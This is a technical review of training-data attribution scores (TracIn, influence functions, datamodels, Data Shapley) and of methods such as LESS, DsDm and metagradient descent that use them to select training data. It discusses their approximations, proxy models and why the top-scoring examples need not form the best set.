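# Selecting training data by attribution scores: feedback loops, validation and the risk of optimising the explanation

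## What an attribution score measures, and what selection asks of it

Training-data attribution estimates how individual training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf, an attribution method gives every training photograph an attribution score, which estimates how much that photograph pushed the classifier towards the answer. Researchers built these methods to explain predictions and to find faulty data, such as mislabelled images. Developers now also use the scores to choose training data, which is the first application reviewed in *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Choosing data requires predicting the effect of examples on a future training run, and a score that is accurate about a finished run can mislead about a new one.

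### Training, and choosing what to train on

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a loss function returns a number, the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the desired one. A language model has a high loss on a document if it gave low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next example or small batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

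A developer selecting training data starts with a candidate pool, which is all the examples that could be used. The pool holds more than the developer can or wants to use, so a budget limits the number or share of candidates selected. The developer also needs to specify the goal, which most attribution-based selection does with a query set, a small collection of target examples such as a few dozen solved mathematics problems. An attribution score estimates how training on a given candidate affects the loss on the query set. The simplest rule, top-k selection, scores each candidate separately and keeps the k highest.

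### The main families of score

The gradient trace follows almost directly from the description of training above. If the model takes one small gradient step on a training example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a query $z'$ falls by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the gradients for $z$ and $z'$. For example, if a two-parameter model has a query gradient of (2, −1) and a candidate gradient of (1, −1), the dot product is 3, so a step on the candidate at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the query loss by about 0.3. A candidate with gradient (−1, 1) would raise it by about the same amount.

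Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this into a method called TracIn by adding up the dot products over $k$ saved checkpoints. With $g_j(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $j$, and $\eta_j$ for the learning rate at that point, the score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\; g_j(z')\cdot g_j(z)$$

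The idealised version records the real change in query loss at every step of one training run, so the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in query loss over that run. The one-step approximation worked well on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Selection methods such as LESS, which picks data for fine-tuning language models, build on the same dot product.

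The influence function came to machine learning from robust statistics, through Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They start from a finished model, with parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss, and imagine giving one example $z$ slightly more weight in that average. The parameters that minimise the new average differ a little from the old ones, and the query loss differs with them. The rate of change is

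$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be another gradient dot product. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without much raising the loss on the rest of the data, so an example gets a large score if it moves the parameters in those directions. A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ would lower the query loss. Many later methods flip the sign so that helpful examples score high.

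Two other families of methods work by retraining the model. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines an example's Data Shapley value as the weighted average of its contribution to performance when it is added to every possible subset of the other data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) re-examines the use of this value for selection. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts how a model will do on a chosen input from the list of examples in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted these functions to the results of hundreds of thousands of image classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the data. A datamodel's coefficients describe a training procedure averaged over many runs, whereas TracIn describes a single run.

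### Removing, reweighting and replacing

These scores all estimate the result of an experiment that is too expensive to run, but not always the same experiment. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. Let $f$ be the quantity the developer measures and $\theta$ the trained parameters. The effect of removing an example $z$ is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, the difference between a model trained without $z$ and one trained with it. The effect of reweighting $z$ to $1+\varepsilon$ is the derivative $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. The effect of replacing the mixture is $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are two compositions of the whole training set. The paper argues that an estimate of one of these effects does not justify conclusions about another.

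A made-up case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a single document in a corpus gives the boiling point of an obscure compound. A model trained without the document answers correctly 5% of the time, a model trained with it 95%, and a model trained with it at double weight 96%. Removing the document lowers accuracy by 90 percentage points, but doubling its weight adds only one, so a method that measures the slope at the current weight would rank it near the bottom. Now suppose the corpus holds two copies. Deleting either one changes almost nothing, a weakness of the removal question that Garima and colleagues point out, but a model trained on a new mixture that omits both would not learn the fact.

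The slope describes the effect of small changes to the current mixture. A new mixture changes thousands or millions of weights at once, setting many to zero, and the examples interact, so the sum of individual scores need not equal the effect of the group. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the sources of toxic text in a small language model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%, while removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores were informative, since a later method that worked with individual tokens cut toxicity at least fourfold, but a document's score poorly predicted the effect of deleting it.

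### What influence functions approximate in neural networks

Koh and Liang also use the effect of reweighting an example to estimate the effect of removing it. Deleting one example out of $n$ is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so they multiply the slope by that amount. For logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum, the predicted changes closely matched those they measured after retraining. They also reported a match for a small convolutional network, but they continued training it from the finished parameters instead of starting from scratch.

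The match does not hold in general. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on handwritten digits, deleted twenty random training examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three references. The table gives rank correlations, which matter for selection because a selection rule uses the order of the scores. A value of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

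| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations over twenty deletions are imprecise, and removing a single example changes a retrained network so little that random differences between runs may hide the effect. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the retraining, but the difference from the last column is too large to be explained by noise.

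That column is the quantity influence functions do track. Bae and colleagues named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the end of training, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term with $D$, a measure of distance between outputs, penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, and the last keeps the parameters near their current values. Together, they make the finished model worse on this one example while changing as little else as possible.

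Leave-one-out retraining differs from this in three ways. A network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one. Practitioners also add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. Finally, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so much of what changes when training continues is due to the extra training. Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, these three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Treating the response as linear and inverting the Hessian inexactly caused only small errors.

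Bae and colleagues reject earlier critics' claim that influence functions are fragile. They conclude that the functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which can still be used to find influential or mislabelled examples. That seems a fair defence of using them for diagnosis, but it supports selection much less. A developer who selects data will train on it, and ordinary training does not hold the model's predictions on the remaining data in place. Selection also tends to discard a large part of the pool. In the same experiments, the straight-line error rose sharply as the share of removed examples grew, and the gap between fresh and continued training also grew.

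Work on larger models has mostly kept the PBRF as its standard of comparison. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), on the influence of whole groups of examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF rather than with the reweighted training objective. A good result on that test does not show how well the estimate would predict retraining. For the reweighting question, a method called MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but only of a training run that has already taken place. It differentiates backwards through the entire run, which takes one such pass for every prediction of interest, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for ways to share that computation across many predictions.

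### Past contribution and future value

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access: being able to rerun the training algorithm, having checkpoints, and having only the finished model, as with models that anyone can download. Someone with only the finished model cannot establish what an example contributed to training, but can still study the model's sensitivity to it, meaning how the model would respond to the example from here on. The paper's reference for sensitivity is the difference between continuing training from the final parameters with the example and without it, averaged over many random orderings of the data.

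This is close to what someone selecting data wants to know, and the results are discouraging. Plain gradient dot products agreed best with further training at the start, but the agreement declined as training continued. Influence-function methods were steadier but never reached the same peak. For the image and text models, agreement was low throughout. The models were small and each experiment left out at most a hundred training examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to large language models. The pattern still makes sense, because a gradient describes the next training step and gives little information about much later ones.

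When checkpoints are available, a document can score highly even if training on it again would barely help. Suppose a model is trained on a document explaining how to convert binary numbers to decimal before it can do such conversions. The document's term in the gradient trace is 1.2 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the next and 0.001 by the last, because the model now converts correctly and both gradients have shrunk to almost nothing. The terms add up to a score of about 1.5, perhaps the highest in the pool, which correctly reflects where the skill came from. But one more pass over the document would lower the query loss by only about 0.001, so the last term is the closest the formula comes to a forecast. Garima and colleagues advise picking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, since late ones add little. That is sensible for explaining a model, but it gives the most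 weight to what the model has already learned.

The same difficulty affects candidates that the model has never seen. Garima and colleagues note that one can still compute the gradient-trace score for such an example, and read it as the influence it would have had on the past training run if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) developed a selection method to address this problem in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. They observe that easy examples need no further training once the model has learnt them, so their method selects points that the model can learn, that matter for the task and that it has not learnt yet. The method reached a given accuracy in far fewer steps than earlier selection methods.

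An example's value can also change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on a hierarchy of living things. The network learnt to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. During the first stage, the example "dog" helped it with "sparrow", but during the second, "dog" did harm. Retraining without the example showed the same pattern, and leaving an example out only during the window of its peak influence did more damage than leaving it out at other times. A single score for the whole run averages out these changes. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), for instance, the influence function gave the same score whether an example was removed from only the last pass through the data or from every pass.

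Past contribution can still be useful for selection. If the chosen data will train a new model from scratch, that model cannot convert binary numbers either, so the document that taught the old one is a reasonable choice. The new model will see it alongside different documents, though, and perhaps at a different stage of training. If the data will continue the existing model's training, a high historical score may be a reason to leave the document out. Conversely, Matlin and colleagues note that material that has contributed little so far can become useful once the model has the prerequisites.

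In their notation, the selector needs $\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$, the change in the measure $f$ that a data change $a$ would cause, given the current checkpoint $\theta_t$, the rest of the mixture $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. An attribution score usually comes without these conditions. For systems whose later training data depend on what they have already learnt, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) adds that one must also state whether the later data stay fixed when the example changes or change along with the model. Rege argues that it makes sense to ask whether an estimate is accurate only after settling this.

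## How scores computed once are used to choose training data

The simplest way to select data with attribution scores is to score the pool, fix the dataset and only then start the final training run, which proceeds as it would on any other dataset. Three designs from 2024 and 2025 compute the scores differently. LESS scores a candidate by the effect of single training steps, DsDm by its estimated effect across whole training runs, and metagradient descent by differentiating the outcome of a run with respect to the candidate's weight.

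### LESS, from warm-up to retraining

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns from instructions paired with good responses. The candidate pool held about 270,000 examples from four public collections. The query set held a handful of solved examples of the target skill, as few as nine for a test of question answering in nine languages.

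LESS starts with a warm-up run, in which the developer trains the base model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data) and saves a checkpoint after each. The random sample stands in for the final training set, which does not exist yet. Ideally, the score would use checkpoints from training on that final set. To save memory, the warm-up uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices instead. A gradient then has less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters.

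At each checkpoint, the developer computes a gradient for every example in the pool. Even LoRA gradients are too large to store for all 270,000 examples, so LESS multiplies each one by a random matrix of 1s and −1s that shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the score depends only on those. Computing and projecting the gradients is the slowest step, taking about 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but the developer can store the results and reuse them for any later target.

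The developer then computes gradients for the query examples and averages them within each subtask, such as one of the nine languages. Each candidate's score is its highest similarity to any subtask, so a strong match to one subtask is enough. The developer trains the final model on the top 5% of the pool, about 13,500 examples.

### The expansion behind the score

The similarity score comes from a first-order expansion of the query loss, which treats the loss as a straight line over a small step. If the parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$, and $g_q$ is the gradient of the query loss, then

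$$L_q(\theta+\delta) \approx L_q(\theta) + g_q\cdot\delta$$

A gradient-descent step on a candidate with gradient $g_c$ sets $\delta = -\eta\, g_c$, which gives the dot-product rule behind TracIn:

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\; g_q\cdot g_c$$

In this example, the model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the query gradient is (1, 2). The table gives the predictions for three candidates.

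| Candidate gradient | Dot product with (1, 2) | Predicted change in query loss | Prediction with rescaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A developer with room for two examples would keep the first two, since a step on the third would raise the query loss.

The last column shows why the optimiser matters. Most developers of language models use Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each coordinate of the step by the typical size of that coordinate in recent gradients. If we ignore the averaging and suppose that Adam divides the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 2, the candidates' steps are proportional to (4, 0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the second and third candidates swap places in the ranking. LESS therefore replaces the candidate's gradient with $\Gamma$,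 the step that Adam would take, using the running averages from the warm-up.

For a candidate $z$ and a subtask $j$, the full score adds up the four checkpoints $\theta_i$, each weighted by the average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$ in its epoch:

$$S(z,j)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\bar g_j(\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\bar g_j$ is the subtask's average gradient. Xia and colleagues preferred the cosine, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors, because the plain dot product favoured short responses. Otherwise the score is the TracIn sum with Adam's step in place of the gradient. Most candidates were not in the warm-up sample, so their scores are hypothetical, like TracIn scores for unseen examples.

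### What LESS gained

Xia and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B. The targets were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects; TydiQA, the test in nine languages; and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The table gives the scores, and those for the selected subsets are averages over three training runs.

| Model trained | Target | Random 5% | 5% scored with the same model | 5% scored with Llama-2-7B | Full pool |
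|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TydiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
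| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons. The paper reports gains of 2 to 5 points, but the gains in its table range from 0.6 to 3.7 when the same model did the scoring and the training. The better-known claim, that training on 5% of the data often works better than training on all of it, held in five of the nine comparisons, three of them with Mistral. For Llama-2-7B, the full pool was better on two of the three targets.

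Methods that need less compute did worse than LESS in these experiments, though later independent comparisons have been less favourable to LESS. With Llama-2-7B, the best alternative was BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, which trailed LESS by 1.7 to 3.5 points. One example may explain the gap. The query was a Bengali reading-comprehension question, and BM25 picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same task.

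The warm-up was essential. When Xia and colleagues took gradients from the base model without a warm-up, the average score was 46.2, against 46.0 for random selection. A warm-up on 5% of the pool raised it to 49.3, and one on the whole pool to 50.5. Part of the difference may arise because the version without a warm-up had to use plain gradients, as Adam's running averages were not available.

### DsDm and the datamodel

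Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, started from the result they wanted, which was the subset of $k$ documents that gives the lowest loss on the target tasks after training. Nobody can train a model on every subset, so they predicted the loss with a datamodel. Theirs is linear, meaning that each document $i$ contributes a fixed amount $w_i$ whenever it is in the training set $S$:

$$\hat L(S)=\sum_{i\in S} w_i$$

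The best subset of size $k$ according to this formula consists of the $k$ documents with the smallest coefficients.

Ilyas and colleagues fitted such coefficients by regression on models trained on random subsets. Suppose the pool has four documents and the budget is two. Models trained on the pairs AB, AC, BC and CD have query losses of 2.0, 2.6, 3.0 and 2.3. The coefficients that reproduce these results are 0.8 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.8 for C and 0.5 for D. A and D have the smallest coefficients, so selection by the datamodel gives the pair AD, which has a predicted loss of 1.3 but was not used to train any of the models. The prediction is correct only if the documents' effects are additive.

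Regression of this kind needs thousands of training runs, far too many for language models. DsDm instead estimates the coefficients with a method called TRAK, from just four language models of 125 million parameters, each trained on about 38% of the pool. TRAK replaces each trained network with an approximation that is linear in the parameters. Training the approximation amounts to logistic regression, for which influence functions are cheap and accurate. With $\phi(q)$ for the query's gradient, projected to 16,384 numbers, and $\Phi$ for the matrix of all the candidates' projected gradients, the estimated effects are

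$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

The diagonal matrix $Q$ gives more weight to candidates that the model predicts poorly. The calculation averages over the four models to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs. In practice, DsDm ranks documents by an influence-function estimate rather than by coefficients fitted to the results of retraining, so its rankings are subject to the weaknesses that such estimates have in neural networks.

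Engstrom and colleagues checked the ranking by training models on the ranked documents. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, a model trained on the worst-scoring documents did much worse than one trained on random documents, even though many of the worst-scoring documents contained questions and answers. The top-ranked documents often looked useless, and included an advertisement for exam-preparation materials.

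The main experiment selected passages from C4, a collection of web text divided into about 217 million passages. The query set combined SQuAD with trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the selected text for about 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words), averaged 38.3% over 15 benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the same model trained on random text. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the computation also averaged 38.3%, so the paper describes the selection as doubling the value of the computation. Three existing filters, two based on similarity to well-edited text and one that removes near-duplicates, did no better than random selection overall.

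All of the gain came from the six tests of reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble SQuAD and *Jeopardy!*. Scores on the other nine fell slightly on average. The improvement on tests outside the query set is real, but it is confined to closely related skills. When the researchers targeted LAMBADA alone, in a smaller model, world knowledge scores were lower than with random selection.

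The doubling also doesn't include the computation needed for scoring. By the paper's figures, training the four small models took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, more than the $2.0\times10^{20}$ used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Computing gradients for the whole pool brought the total to roughly $9\times10^{20}$. A developer would save computation overall only by training a much larger model or by reusing the scores many times, as Engstrom and colleagues intend.

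### Differentiating through the training run

LESS and DsDm both approximate the effect of training data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes an exact derivative instead. It treats the entire training run as a function that takes each example's weight and returns the final model's loss on the query set. The gradient of this function, called a metagradient, shows how slightly raising each weight would change that loss.

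Unlike a gradient dot product, the metagradient accounts for how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. Suppose a step on a training example shifts the parameters by one unit in a useful direction, and every later step halves the remaining shift. After ten more steps, about a thousandth of the unit is left. A dot product computed at the time of the original step would count the whole unit, whereas the metagradient counts only the thousandth, because the chain rule multiplies together the effects of all the later steps.

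Like MAGIC, the method works backwards through the run, which requires the model's state at every step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the researchers' algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, then divides the last segment in the same way, and works backwards from there. For a run of 1,000 steps with $k=10$, REPLAY holds at most about 30 states at a time and carries out about four times the original number of training steps, in addition to the differentiation itself.

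Exact derivatives are not always useful. In ordinary training, a tiny change in the data can greatly alter the rest of the run, and the metagradients were often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjusted the training procedure so that its outcome changed smoothly with the data, for example by using wider networks, moving normalisation layers and adding a small constant inside Adam's formula.

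The algorithm tracks how many copies of each example in the pool are in the training set. It trains a model on a random selection, computes the metagradient, and goes through part of the pool, adding a copy of each example that would lower the query loss and removing a copy of each that would raise it. It then trains a new model and repeats the process. The many rounds of scoring all use complete trial runs and finish before the final model is trained. The metagradient only approximates the effect of adding a copy, because it measures the effect of extra weight at a single late step, such as step 2,800 of 3,125, while a copy affects training wherever it appears.

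The researchers tested the method on DataComp-small, a competition that fixes the model and the training procedure and lets entrants choose only the data. They selected from a list of 12.8 million captioned images, about 80% of which were still available online. They trained a CLIP model, which matches images to text, on 12.8 million examples, counting repeats. Across 38 benchmarks, metagradient selection beat the previous best entry, EcoDatum, by about as much as EcoDatum had beaten training on unfiltered data. For most of those benchmarks, the query set included examples of the same task that were separate from the test examples, so the result shows how well the method works when the developer knows in advance which tasks will be tested.

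They also repeated the LESS experiment with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and the same four instruction collections. Training on the full pool gave 35.2% on BBH and 41.2% on MMLU. Data chosen by LESS gave 35.2% and 41.8%, and metagradient selection gave 36.7% and 42.5%. The comparison slightly disadvantages LESS because it used the variant in which a different model computes the scores. The BBH result is also uncertain, since a test of 920 questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. Metagradient selection also adjusted 270,679 counts to fit only 23 query examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU. Over successive rounds, the loss on those examples fell increasingly far below the loss on held-out ones, so the researchers used the held-out examples to decide when to stop.

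### Scoring with a smaller model

All three methods need gradients, which take more compute to calculate for larger models. Developers therefore often compute the scores with a proxy model, which is smaller or needs less compute than the one they intend to train. DsDm used 125-million-parameter models to choose data for models up to ten times larger. Xia and colleagues point out that LESS scores should transfer if the dot products between examples' gradients are similar in the two models.

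Their results suggest that one model's scores are often good enough for choosing another model's training data. When Llama-2-7B's scores were used to choose data for the other two models, those models did better than with their own scores in three of six cases, worse in two and equally well in one. Pythia-14M is far too weak to do the tasks itself, but its scores still picked out useful data for versions hundreds of times larger. This suggests that the scores mostly capture something general about the examples, such as the type of task, and little that is specific to the model being trained.

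In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) studied the limits of proxies by training models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and data chosen by DsDm, and comparing their losses on six test sets. A dataset that gave a low loss in a 57-million-parameter model usually did so in a 760-million-parameter model trained with 175 times as much computation. The small model's losses accounted for 97% or more of the variation in the large model's losses on four of the test sets, 89% on a fifth and 65% on SQuAD. This relationship held even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest proxy, trained with 1/370 of the large model's computation, was unreliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

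Those ten datasets differ widely. Ranking individual documents is harder, and the evidence for it is weaker. In image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well attribution scores predicted the large model's loss after retraining on random subsets. The correlation was 0.21 with scores from the large model and 0.19 with scores from a proxy a thousand times smaller. The proxy did almost as well as the large model, but both correlations were low.

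They also tested selection by using DsDm with proxies of different sizes to choose text for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy produced better results than random selection on SQuAD and LAMBADA, the only two targets tested. As the proxies got smaller, however, the benefit began to shrink when their training used about a quarter of the large model's computation. The factor of 175, which comes from comparing whole datasets, is therefore not a reliable guide to how small a proxy for selection can be.

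### What has followed the 2024 methods

LESS and DsDm are now mainly reference points, and much of the later work tries to reduce the computation needed for scoring. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that extracting the gradients takes 97% to 99.7% of the computation in LESS for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and training takes the rest.

LESSER uses the gradient of the output layer alone, the part of the network that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. For an example with response tokens $y_t$, this gradient is

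$$\sum_t \big(p_t - e_{y_t}\big)\,h_t^\top$$

where $h_t$ is the internal state before token $t$, $p_t$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The model computes $h_t$ and $p_t$ whenever it reads the example, so there is no need to propagate gradients back through the network. LESSER also skips the warm-up. Together, these changes cut the computation for the gradients by a factor of 9.7.

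Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four models, five tasks and a pool of about 197,000 examples. Models trained on LESSER's selections scored an average of 1.3 points away, in either direction, from models trained on LESS's, and 2.6 points away from models trained on random data. LESSER, which takes less compute, is thus a reasonable substitute for LESS, though the difference between them is half the difference from random data. The two methods ranked individual examples differently, but the average gradients of the sets they chose were more alike than those of sets chosen by other methods. This similarity may explain why LESSER works without the warm-up that LESS needed, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

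*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a second model to imitate the scores. It first computes LESS-style gradient similarities between a few thousand candidates and queries. It then trains an encoder, a small network that turns each text into a list of numbers, until the similarity between two texts' lists reproduces the ranking. Scoring a document then takes one pass through the 68-million-parameter encoder. For a target model with 4 billion parameters, this was 35 times faster than an efficient gradient method.

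Influcoder imitated the gradient scores well on familiar data. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000, it scored 0.646 and LESS scored 0.659, where 1 is perfect. Influcoder took about six minutes, including its training, and LESS took 80. Its rank correlation with the true gradient scores was 0.60 on new examples from the collection used in training, but the imitation failed on general web text, where the correlation was 0.06. A developer would therefore have to retrain the encoder for each new kind of pool. The encoder also learns the errors in the gradient scores it copies, and Kachler and colleagues did not train models on the data it chose.

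AirRep, an earlier encoder that Kachler and colleagues describe, avoids that last problem by learning from the measured losses of thousands of small training runs. This makes it more like the original datamodels, but it requires much more computation at the start. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) also train a network to score examples, but derive its training signal from the loss on a target validation set. They found that simply adding such a network to existing methods made training unstable and led it to keep relying on features that are easy to learn, so they designed a new objective for the network.

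*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) also applies the idea behind metagradients, but to generating data instead of selecting it. It trains a generator to write new examples and evaluates them by their effect on a model trained on them for several steps. The target can be any property of the trained model that has a gradient. Because the examples are generated, the developer doesn't need a pool that already contains the right ones.

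## Why the highest-scoring points need not form the best set

Top-k selection can fail even when every score is exactly right. Taking the k highest scores gives the set with the largest total score, which is the best set only if a set's value increases with that total. This additivity assumption is explicit in the linear datamodel behind DsDm. LESS also relies on it, because it scores each candidate without regard to the others it selects.

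Suppose the query set has ten problems. Document A teaches a model to solve six of them, a near-copy of A teaches the same six, and document B teaches the other four. If a document's score is the number of problems it teaches on its own, the two copies get 6 each and B gets 4. A developer with room for two documents would take both copies, and the model would solve six problems, whereas A and B together would teach it all ten. Scoring both copies below B would fix this, but a developer with room for only one document would then take B instead of A, and the model would solve four problems instead of six. To give the best choice in both cases, a score would have to rank A above B and B above the second copy, which is impossible if it treats the copies alike.

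A set of documents is worth less than the sum of its parts when the documents are redundant, and more when they complement each other. For example, a document that defines a notation and another that contains worked problems in that notation may each be useless alone but valuable together. If the developer scores them one at a time, both get zero and top-k selection takes neither.

### Exact scores in linear regression

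Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that such failures occur even in linear regression, where the exact effect of deleting each point is easy to compute. They studied how to find the k points whose removal would change a prediction most. This task differs from choosing training data, but the usual shortcut, ranking points by their individual effects, relies on the same assumption that the highest-scoring points form the best set.

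One failure involves copies. Suppose the data contain $c$ copies of a point with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point can pull the fitted line towards itself. Compared with removing one copy, removing all of them changes the prediction by a factor of

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If a point appears three times in the data and each copy has a leverage of 0.3, removing all three copies changes the prediction 2.1/0.1, or 21, times as much as removing one, where additivity would predict 3 times. Each copy looks unimportant because the remaining copies keep the fitted line close to its original position. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. In the opposite case, cancellation, removing either of two points alone raises the prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one.

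Top-k selection can therefore keep too few copies of an example or too many. Each copy has a leave-one-out score close to zero, so selecting by that score may drop them all. Selecting by a score for what an example teaches on its own may keep them all, because each copy scores high.

One remedy is to choose one point at a time, refitting the model and rescoring the remaining points each time. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which included a small neural network, this greedy procedure found sets with more influence than one-off scoring did at every set size. They also proved that it handles cancellation between two points, provided that the best pair includes the most influential single point. The procedure still fails on amplification, because it chooses the wrong point first and cannot remove it later.

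*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that greedy selection can miss the best set because it builds each set by adding to the previous one, and the best set of two need not contain the best set of one. Suppose there are ten problems. One document, the generalist, teaches three of the first five and three of the last five, while two specialist documents each teach all of one group of five. The generalist is the best single document, with six problems. The best pair is the two specialists, with ten, but a greedy selector starts with the generalist and can reach only eight by adding a specialist.

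The linear datamodeling score, the usual test of attribution methods, also assumes additivity. The test involves training models on random subsets of the data and measuring how well the summed attribution scores predict the results. Hu and colleagues ask whether a method that does well on this test is better at attribution or just fits the assumption more closely. Top-scoring subsets often consist mostly of near-copies, which is rare in random subsets, so a good result on the test gives limited reassurance about the set a developer would choose.

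### Two worlds with the same scores

Data Shapley seems better suited to selection, because it averages an example's contribution over every possible subset of the others. In the ten-problem example, the two copies split the credit and get 3 each, while B gets 4. Top-k selection with a budget of two takes B and one copy, which is the best pair. With a budget of one, however, it would wrongly take B instead of a copy.

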